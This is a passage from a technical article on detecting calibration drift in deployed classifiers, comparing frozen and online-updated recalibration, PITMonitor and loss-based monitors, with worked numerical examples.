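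The same conflict should arise with online recalibration, though mainly when drift is slow. In the stream where every score is 0.8, the vehicle rate suddenly falls from 80% to 50%. A chart designed to detect a halving of the odds, with a fixed threshold of log 200, would need about 32 labels to raise an alarm if the forecast stayed at 0.8. Online Platt scaling needs about 300 labels to get halfway to the new rate, so the alarm would usually come before recalibration had corrected much of this sudden drop.

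Now suppose the rate falls by the same amount over 100,000 labels, and the system refits its correction on the latest 500. The corrected forecast lags by about 250 labels and is too high by less than 0.001 on average. At a forecast of 0.8, the chart's sum tends to rise only if the forecast is more than 0.06 too high, so the chart would probably never raise an alarm. The corrected forecasts don't need one, but the operator would not learn that the network's own scores had become 0.30 too high.

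### Monitoring raw and corrected probabilities together

Monitoring the raw scores as well would reveal this drift, but only if the test allows for miscalibration that was there from the start. A simple way to do this is to keep a frozen copy of the correction fitted at deployment and run a second chart on its output. In the slow-drift example, the frozen forecast would be 0.06 too high after about 21,000 labels, and the evidence would then begin to build up. Minato and colleagues restored detection in a similar way, with a forest that did not replace its trees, but its accuracy after a severe change was about 24 points lower than the adaptive forest's. A frozen correction avoids this loss of accuracy because the system can use it only for monitoring and still issue the updated forecasts.

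The two charts together help to locate the problem:

| Frozen correction | Updated correction | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | The data have changed and the updates have kept up | Investigate, and check refinement |
| Alarm | Alarm | The updates are too slow, or the map has the wrong shape | Update faster, change the map or retrain |
| No alarm | Alarm | The updates are doing harm | Return to the frozen correction and check the labels |

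Neither Franck and colleagues nor Minato and colleagues tested this pairing on an updated correction, so its detection rates are unknown.

Farran's PITMonitor tests whether calibration has changed, not whether it is good, so it can monitor raw scores without a frozen correction. It converts each outcome into its position within the forecast distribution and ranks that position among earlier ones. If the miscalibration is stable, every rank is equally likely. In 10,000 simulated streams where a neural network predicted a continuous quantity, the monitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 steps for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the input space. The monitor also raises alarms when calibration improves, and it becomes less sensitive after a long stable period. With yes-or-no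 labels, it would need random tie-breaking, which adds noise.

Calibration charts can still fail to show a loss of skill, because forecasts can lose refinement and stay calibrated. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, 2025) instead monitor the adapted model's loss, including its Brier score. Their test raises an alarm when a lower bound on the average loss so far exceeds an upper bound on the original model's loss by more than a chosen tolerance. The test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but a long period of low loss delays detection. If the Brier score is 0.10 for 10,000 steps and then rises to 0.15, the average takes another 6,667 steps to rise by more than a tolerance of 0.02, even before allowing for noise.

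Schirmer and colleagues also offer a version for streams without labels, which uses the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for its loss. The uncertainty must still separate high-loss cases from low-loss ones, though it doesn't have to be calibrated. Drift that makes the network confidently wrong can break this condition, and the operator can't check for that without labels.
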